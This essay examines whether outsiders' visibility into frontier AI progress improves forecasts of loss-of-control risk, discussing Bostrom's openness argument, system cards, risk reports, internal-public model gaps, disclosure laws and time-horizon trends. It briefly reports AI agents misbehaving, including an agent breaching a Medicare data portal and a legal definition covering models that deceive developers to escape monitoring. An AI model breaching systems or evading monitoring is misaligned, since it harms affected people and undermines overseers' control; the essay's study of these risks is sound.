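# Does seeing AI progress in advance help societies prepare and improve forecasts of losing control of AI?

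## The argument that foresight helps

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) know more than outsiders about how well their newest models perform, which models their staff already use inside the company, and what the next ones are expected to do. Visibility is the extent to which outsiders, including government officials, independent researchers, rival firms and the general public, share that knowledge. Visibility might help them foresee several dangers, including control-related risk, or loss-of-control risk, which is the risk that advanced AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct.

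In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that seeing AI progress gives people foresight, which could help them both adapt to AI and keep it under control. The idea has since entered company policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, commits the company to publishing results for major deployments so that the public knows what the most advanced AI can do, though OpenAI may redact or summarise them (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues ask for similar disclosures about the models that developers use for their own research and engineering. They argue that knowing these models' capabilities would mainly help outsiders judge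 how risky the models might be and how fast AI is progressing inside the company.

### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom defines openness about capabilities as sharing what machine intelligence can do at a given time and when to expect further advances. A developer can measure what its model does today, but it has to forecast when the next advance will come and, like anyone else, may get the date wrong.

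Bostrom writes that outsiders who can see AI progress in advance could more easily influence it or adapt to it. He expects a diffuse benefit, because societies that see a technological revolution coming can plan for it. For example, a labour ministry might redesign its retraining schemes, or a hospital might put off buying equipment that will soon be obsolete. He also suggests a more specific benefit, which is that people could forecast control-related risks more accurately. This would lead to more investment in solutions "in states of the world where they are particularly needed."

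AI might be hard to control and arrive early, or it might be easy to control or arrive so late that researchers have decades to work on the problem. A funder who cannot tell which is true has to spend the same amount on safety in either case, and will probably spend too little if AI is dangerous and too much if it is safe. A funder with a good forecast can spend more when the danger is greater. The claim is therefore about matching safety spending to the danger, and total spending could stay the same or even fall if the forecast were reassuring.

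Whether foresight helps societies prepare is harder to check than whether it improves forecasts of losing control of AI. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), transparency helps expose malpractice and lets the public respond to it, but its effects are diffuse and indirect and therefore often difficult to measure. Improvements in forecasts should be easier to detect, because each step in the argument that foresight improves them can be examined separately.

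### The control problem

Bostrom defines the control problem as how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. He distinguishes it from what he calls the political problem, how to get the people and institutions that hold such AI to use it for the common good. Solving the first problem without the second could be disastrous, for example if an AI faithfully served a tyrant.

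*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a set of argument maps from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes the two kinds of solution in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Developers can limit what a system can do, or they can shape its aims. Bostrom argues that limits are unreliable against a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, because it would probably see ways of acting on the world that people had overlooked. That leaves shaping its aims as the only method that might work, and nobody knew how to do that when he wrote the book.

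Foresight matters to this problem because some control work may be impossible until the rest of the system exists. Bostrom imagines a case in which designing, building and testing the controls takes six months after the AI is otherwise complete. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait that long, but one with a rival close behind may lose its lead. He also worries that if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the field could run the safe one without being overtaken.

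In *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than how it compares with the speed of work on control. By this measure, foresight helps if it speeds up control work more than AI progress. If a clearer view of the future brought more money and talent into AI generally, and safety work got only its usual share, the ratio would not improve and people would have less time.

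### Why knowing what AI can do differs from having the code

Bostrom argues that openness has several dimensions and that a developer can be more open on one than on another. In his paper, "openness" without qualification means releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He treats openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals and governance separately because their consequences differ.

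Sharing code and science brings competitors closer together, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers then end up near the front, and the leader loses spare time it might have used for safety work. By contrast, telling people that a model can run a week-long software project does not tell them how to build it. Bostrom stresses that the planning benefit requires openness only about a project's plans and capabilities, so developers could, at least in theory, provide foresight without sharing detailed technical information.

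Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, makes much the same distinction between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines, who sits on an ethics board). She considers papers less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a system from a paper. She also suggests that developers could publish the part of the code that specifies what a system is optimising and withhold the part that does the optimising.

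Some disclosures that help outsiders foresee AI progress can also help competitors. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to models used for privileged work such as AI research, because a shift in that share helps outsiders estimate how capable the models are and how quickly AI research is becoming automated. But the same figures could reveal research strategy, and details about model families could alert a competitor to a new training run long before release. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted third parties.

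### How sure Bostrom was

He is not very sure that foresight would help. Just before describing the benefits, he writes that it is "not immediately clear" what effect a clearer view of the future would have on the control problem or the political problem. He then hedges the benefits with "may be expected to" and "could". In his concluding discussion, he calls the effect of openness about capabilities and expectations "mixed", but openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it does not spill over into other forms of openness.

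A footnote to the sentence about better forecasts gives a counterargument. In one simple model, more transparency about capabilities worsens the race between developers and makes it less likely that anyone solves the control problem. Bostrom cites nothing to support the sentence, which is a plausible conjecture in a paper that describes its own conclusions as tentative.

Readers have sometimes overstated Bostrom's confidence that openness helps. Krakovna, for example, says he thinks openness about strategic information is likely beneficial in both the short and the long term. That is a fair summary of his view on goals and governance, but it is too strong for capabilities, because his abstract lists "possibly capability" alongside source code and science among the kinds of openness that could intensify competition.

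### The older argument from Drexler

*Superintelligence* contains a related argument, which Bostrom credits to the engineer Eric Drexler and which Häggström quotes in full. Let X be a dangerous technology (Drexler's was molecular nanotechnology). The risks of X are great, and reducing them takes a period of serious preparation. That preparation begins only when much of society takes X seriously, which happens only when a large research effort is already under way. An effort that starts earlier takes longer to produce X because its tools are more primitive, and this leaves more time to prepare. The conclusion is that a serious effort to build X should start at once.

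The argument concludes that researchers should hurry to build X. It seems at first to support visibility too, because people prepare for what they take seriously, and they might take AI seriously if they could see it coming. The Karlsruhe maps substitute machine superintelligence for X and rightly present the result as an argument against slowing development. Suppose an effort begun in 2020 needs 25 years and one begun in 2030 needs only 20. The early start gives five more years of preparation, but it also brings X in 2045 instead of 2050.

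Supporters of visibility can accept only part of this argument. If good information could make people take AI seriously before a large research effort existed, Drexler's premise about research efforts would be false and his conclusion would not follow. If it could not, visibility would have helped little in the early years. A large effort plainly exists today, so the premise no longer bears on the choice between more visibility and less. The argument also makes public seriousness necessary for preparation ("only once"), but the case for visibility works only if seriousness is close to sufficient, and people can take a danger very seriously and do nothing about it.

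Bostrom used the argument to illustrate what he calls second-guessing, and did not endorse it either. Second-guessing means choosing a message or policy for the reaction it will provoke in people one assumes are irrational. He warned that widespread use of such tactics would "kill candor". Häggström considered using Drexler's argument to defend his own work on general AI but felt very uneasy about it, because when public debate consists of strategic statements, people soon can't tell what anyone believes. The case for visibility rests instead on the hope that people will respond sensibly to accurate information.

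### What makes a forecast accurate

Bostrom does not define "more accurate forecasting", which covers both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities of danger to the cases that turn out dangerous than to the ones that turn out safe.

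In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 will prove dangerous. A warning sign appears in 20 of the systems. Eight of those 20 are dangerous, as are two of the other 80. Ana ignores the sign, while Ben and Carl use it. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for dangerous, 0 for safe), so lower is better.

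| Forecaster | Chance given to the 20 with the sign | Chance given to the other 80 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% | 2.5% | 0.068 |
| Carl | 90% | 50% | 0.298 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help inspectors decide where to look. If they have time to examine 20 systems and rely on her, they will find two of the dangerous ones on average, as they would by choosing at random. With Ben's forecasts they find eight. Carl has by far the worst score of the three, but inspectors using his forecasts also find eight, because he ranks the systems just as Ben does. However, a government that believed Carl would prepare for 58 dangerous systems when there are 10.

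Bostrom's hope that investment will go where it is most needed depends mainly on discrimination, while calibration matters more for deciding how much to spend in total. Neither is easy to check for the event that worries him most, a transition to superintelligence that goes wrong, because nobody will observe enough transitions to measure how often that happens. A forecaster's record therefore has to come from smaller and more frequent events, and a good record on those may not carry over.

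### The chain that has to hold

For visibility to reduce control-related risk in the way Bostrom describes, five things have to happen in order:

1. Outsiders learn what AI systems can do and what their developers expect next.
2. This improves their forecasts of what AI will be able to do.
3. Better capability forecasts improve their forecasts of losing control.
4. Somebody with money or authority decides differently because of the risk forecast.
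5. The decision has its effect before the danger arrives.

The diffuse benefit does not depend on all five steps, since a ministry can plan for changes in the labour market without any view on loss of control. The specific benefit requires all five, so it can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. For example, if each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is only illustrative, since in reality each step can hold partly.

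The first link fails if the most capable models stay inside the company, or if information about them comes out too late to tell people anything new. It also fails if published scores no longer show differences between models. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research engineering and software engineering, but note that the strongest models may already score near the maximum on both.

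Even perfect knowledge of today's models might barely improve a forecast. Progress could come in jumps that can't be predicted from past results. Or outsiders using public information might already forecast about as well as anyone can, in which case inside information from AI companies would add little.

To infer risk from capability, a forecaster needs evidence that would look different in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that AI is hard to control, and then learns that progress is very fast. If fast progress is equally likely whether control is hard or easy, her estimate should stay at 10%, though she has learned something about when the problem will come. If fast progress were three times as likely when control is hard, she should raise her estimate to 25%.

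A good risk forecast also has to reach somebody able and willing to act on it. That person may not exist, may distrust the forecast, or may draw the wrong lesson from it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that sees a rival shifting computing power towards internal research may feel compelled to speed up its own research.

The last step depends on lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the event it warns of. Money arrives faster than trained researchers, and some research takes just as long however many people work on it. If the control work takes six months, as in Bostrom's example, and the warning comes three months before the event, the work may not be finished in time even if the forecast is right and the funder is generous.

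## What outsiders can see, and how late

Outsiders learn most about an AI model after its developer releases it, because they can then test it themselves. Until then, they depend on what the developer publishes, a few evaluators with access inside the company and, since January 2026, state disclosure law. The two main kinds of document developers publish are system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests and usually come out with the model, and risk reports, in which developers argue how dangerous their current models are and why.

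| Channel | Who sees it | How soon | Who chooses the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Anyone with an account | Often months after staff start using them | The developer picks the model and its safeguards |
| Benchmark indices | Everyone | Usually after release | Independent testers |
| System cards | Everyone | Usually on release day | The developer, above a legal minimum |
| Risk reports | Everyone sees a public version, and chosen reviewers see more | February and August 2026 at Anthropic | The developer |
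| Company figures on automated research | Everyone | Within weeks | The developer |
| Reports to state officials | Mostly the officials | Days for grave incidents, about three months for internal models | Legislators set the topics and developers write the text |

### Testing released models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models over time. Epoch AI publishes each model's score and release date. The highest score among released models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out.

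This index is unusually trustworthy because no developer controls it, but it is not very precise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress.

Experience with a released model can also make up for a weak company report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed the argument in May. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Its own testing persuaded it, along with the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. By then, people outside Anthropic had been using the model for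 three months. The lack of such reports would not have been as reassuring if the public had never used the model.

### What developers write about themselves

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Google's delay was probably more serious than OpenAI's omission, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of any released model on Epoch AI's index at the time. GPT-4.1 scored about five points below a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier.

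In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public. Outsiders learned that Mythos was far ahead of earlier models, but they could not check why. Anthropic credited the improvement to human researchers, not help from AI, based on interviews with the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research.

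Risk reports have the same weakness. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and Anthropic summarised all of these itself. METR found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. This was a small error in a small survey, but a reader with only the summary would have struggled to notice it.

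Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. An early warning loses much of its value when it takes that long to reach the public, although Anthropic and METR's staff could have acted on this one sooner.

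METR had seen a private version of the August report and much other internal data as part of a wider assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

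Companies publish their figures on automated research much sooner. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

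Each company invents its own measure, however, and the choice greatly affects what readers conclude. Infobae reported in October that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Readers might conclude from that figure that the company's research was almost fully automated, but from the 26% that people still led most of it. Both figures may be correct, since writing code is only part of research. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models to calculate the 26%, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

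### How far internal models are ahead

The internal–public gap is the difference between a developer's best model in internal use and its best released model. It can be measured in capability or in time. A chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic makes it possible to estimate the company's gap, because it shows released and internal models on the same capability index. The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's, and METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it.

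Brinton's November 2026 post *If it's not safe for the public* used the chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back the public release of Fable.

Converting points into months requires a rate of progress, and several are available. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year covers released models from all developers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two rates from Anthropic's index, one before Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and one after.

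| Rate of progress | Points a year | 5 points | 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, released models | 14 | 4.3 months | 4.6 months |
| Anthropic's index, before Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 3.9 months | 4.2 months |
| Anthropic's index, after Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 2.1 months | 2.3 months |

The last row best matches Brinton's data, since it uses the same company's index and roughly the same period. Scores on the two indices are not directly comparable, because Anthropic includes internal benchmarks. The faster rate also comes from very few models, and Mythos Preview strongly influences it. A range of two to four months seems about right.

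The dates of one model give a rough check. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos by late February. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5, which Patel (discussed below) treats as its public counterpart, on 9 June. The public waited about six weeks to hear about the model and about three and a half months to use something like it. The six-week delay matters more for what outsiders can see, though reading a system card is a poor substitute for months of use by thousands of people with no stake in the result.

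Brinton's figure could be too low or too high as a measure of how far outsiders' knowledge lags. It is counted from when most staff had access, and the researchers who built a model will have seen its results earlier, which would make the figure too low. But it could also be too high, because it ignores other companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, nearly seven weeks before Fable 5 came out, and it scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, less than a point below Fable 5. Outsiders could use it to learn roughly what a model of that strength could do.

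Developers also run their models on a larger scale than customers can afford. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. A capability index doesn't measure this difference, so two people with the same model could still have quite different ideas of what AI can do.

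The gap can hide a change in the trend as well as the latest score. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored about where the old trend predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. If he is right, people outside the company had good reason to hold a view that people inside already knew was doubtful.

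### Whether the gap will widen

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives four reasons:

1. When progress speeds up, the same delay in months covers a larger difference in capability.
2. Releasing a model takes work that internal use does not, such as building misuse filters and user interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, and training the model to design slides. A company racing to improve its AI will resent the distraction.
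3. If each release threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that the public or the government will turn on them.
4. The leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

The first reason is largely arithmetic, since a three-month delay corresponded to about 3.9 points at Anthropic's earlier rate of progress and corresponds to about 7.2 at the later one. It is less clear whether the delay itself will grow. Long delays have happened before; for example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

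Developers also have strong commercial reasons to release models, because they need revenue to pay for computing power and customers can switch to a rival. Epoch AI lists seven Claude models released between early February and late July 2026. From late April to late July, the strongest releases from OpenAI and Anthropic scored within 1.5 points of each other, so either company would have risked losing customers by holding back a model for long.

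But competition only forces a company to match what its rivals sell. A company whose best internal model is well ahead can release a weaker one that still wins customers, and keep the best for its own research. The five-point gap opened during a period of frequent releases, which suggests that commercial pressure limits the gap without closing it. Patel's fourth reason would then apply mainly to a company with a large lead, while stopping releases would be much more expensive for two companies with similarly capable models.

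Safety concerns now add to Patel's reasons. Parekh summarises a 24 November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, which found that many staff at the two companies now think their strongest internal models would be unsafe to release. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which slows progress inside the company too. Still, the existing internal models remain ahead of the public ones, and the gap will probably widen while the pause on releases lasts.

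### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, so a weeks-long delay like Google's would now probably break the law.

SB 53 requires the public report when a developer releases a model. For models used internally, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so state officials may learn of a danger from an unreleased model while everyone else, including other governments, does not. The summaries also don't have to include the scores that would help someone forecast progress.

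Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

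A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits may matter more than whether companies have 72 hours or 15 days to report. A deadline does little if a company misjudges what it has to report, and an auditor could find such mistakes by comparing the company's reports with its records.

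### How late news of incidents arrives

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which implies a delay of two to four months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so by September officials may have been learning about the behaviour of a system that was already out of date.

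SB 53's 15-day reporting rule would probably not have covered the breach. The rule applies to "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects could easily fall outside all of these, and California's officials would have had no duty to notify the Australian government.

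The timing of the Medicare case was not unusual. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. So the public waited up to five and a half months to hear about a typical case.

Delays like these can mislead people about the trend. Suppose agents misbehave equally often every month and each case takes about four months to become public. In October, the public record would show many cases up to June and almost none since, and a reader could think the problem had gone away. Epidemiologists face the same problem because recent infections take time to reach the official count, and they correct for it by estimating how long reports usually take. Anyone using AI incidents to forecast loss of control would have to do the same, and would need developers to publish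 both the date of each incident and the date they discovered it.

### Why developers may overstate or understate progress

A developer that wants investors, customers and recruits has reason to make its progress look impressive. Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude, for example, came from a securities filing. The law punishes false statements to investors, but a company can still choose the most flattering of several true statements. People who want AI to slow down may also stress how fast it is advancing. Parekh suggests, as devil's advocate, that if governments will not act, alarm from inside the companies may be the next best way to slow the industry.

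Companies also have reasons to understate progress. Being frank about a new method could help rivals, and being frank about a new capability could bring regulation or trigger requirements in the company's own safety rules. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration", which gives the company a reason to prefer estimates just below double.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In the public risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private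 report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible because the central estimate was below two. But it left out the uncertainty, which was the most useful part for judging the estimate against a threshold of two. Anthropic does not seem to have tried very hard to hide this uncertainty, since it gave METR the private version and let METR publish its disagreement. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

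A developer may exaggerate its progress to investors but play it down near a safety threshold, so discounting all its claims equally would make some estimates worse. Testing a released model helps correct both errors. For an unreleased model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word or that of an evaluator whose evidence the developer can redact.

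## From visible progress to forecasts of capability

Forecasters usually choose a measure of capability, plot how it has grown, and assume it will keep growing in much the same way. Since 2025 the best-known measure has been METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The main alternative to extending a trend is to name achievements that would show a larger change was near, and then watch for them.

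### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first measures people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for tasks that lack reliable human results. Then it runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

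p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here T is the time a task takes a person, H is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of H/4^(1/b), which is a quarter of H if b is 1 and a sixteenth if b is 0.5. So a model with a long 50% horizon may still be unreliable on quite short tasks.

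A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take an experienced employee rather less than two hours.

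### Extending the trend

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential. An S-shaped curve would allow for progress levelling off, but because growth had shown no sign of slowing, small changes in the data would have greatly changed the predicted ceiling.

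With exponential growth, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. To find when the horizon will reach some target, a forecaster counts the doublings needed, log₂(target/H₀), and multiplies by d.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish (their time horizon) is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and compares growth at that rate with growth at the older doubling time of seven months.

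| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | If d is 3.6 months | If d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four work weeks (160 hours) | 2.0 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

The two forecasts are about seven months apart for a four-week task and more than two and a half years apart for a ten-year one. A mistake about today's horizon matters less over long periods. If the true horizon is 20 hours, every date in a column moves back by one doubling time, however distant the target.

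A doubling time of seven months is defensible, even though recent growth has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their budgets. November's figure shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast allows for one as late as 2027.

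The bottom row of the table is also hard to interpret. In January 2026 METR warned that speculating about the effects of horizons of months or years was "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length involve working with others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that long software projects may mostly be collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could divide a project of almost any size among themselves, and a ten-year horizon would add little. She thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

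### Saturated tests and sudden jumps

Benchmarks stop being informative when the best models pass nearly everything in them. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Cotra, who works there, counted 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, so the uncertainty about this one model equaled 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

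By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The longer tasks in the November update help, but METR has had to estimate how long a person would need for some of them. Across the field, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. When that happens, forecasters have to join old tests to new ones, and any error in the join looks like a change in the rate of progress.

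Jumps are harder to deal with than saturation because better tests would not remove them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, which was announced two months later, and converted the gain on Anthropic's capability index into about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon. That would put Mythos's time horizon at 87 hours. At one doubling every seven months, the same gain would have taken 20 months.

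The 87-hour estimate was probably too high. In November, METR estimated a horizon of about a work week for newer models, and although the tasks had changed by then, a model announced in April is unlikely to have had twice that horizon. But even half the estimated jump would have made a forecast from February too low. It would also have left the forecaster unsure whether to continue the old slope from a higher starting point or draw a steeper one.

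### Early-warning milestones

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested another approach, in which experts map which capabilities depend on which others. A capability that many others depend on makes a good warning sign, like the canaries miners used to detect gas, because its arrival suggests that several more may follow. The method doesn't require anyone to predict a date, so it would suit a government that wants to prepare a plan now and adopt it only when there is a reason to.

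Sarma and colleagues say planners should rethink any assumption that advanced AI is far off when AI reaches either of two milestones: it can complete multi-week software projects on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first milestone may already have happened. Cotra describes agents that by early March 2026 had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), work that would have taken people weeks or months. But the agents had unusually precise specifications and produced imperfect results, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the milestone had not been reached. It is also unclear whether the second has happened. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but there is no agreed way to convert that figure into how much research AI had "substantially automated".

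A canary can also mislead when developers reach the milestone by an unexpected route. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it could do little except play chess. Missing a real advance would be more dangerous, for example if a system became able to automate AI research without first passing a milestone that experts had thought necessary.

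Milestones work best with a precise test and a named person who decides whether a system has passed. Their greatest weakness is that they may give little warning, because a capability that depends closely on the milestone may arrive soon after it. Planners would probably do well to use trends to estimate how long they have and milestones to detect when those estimates are wrong.

### How past forecasts have done

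Forecasters badly underestimated language models in the early 2020s. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022 and did not expect a score of 50% until 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the best score in June 2022 was 50%. The forecasters came closer on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where they predicted 57% and the result was 68%.

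The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the tournament gave 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Long-range forecasts moved sharply over the same period. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. The median depends so much on wording that it is a poor guide to the date, but a shift in the same direction on both questions is still somewhat informative.

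Forecasts for 2026 have been much closer. Extending the old seven-month trend from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 would have given about 10 hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 40 hours that METR then found. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed that the doubling time in 2025 was only about 135 days, and using that figure would have given about 24 hours.

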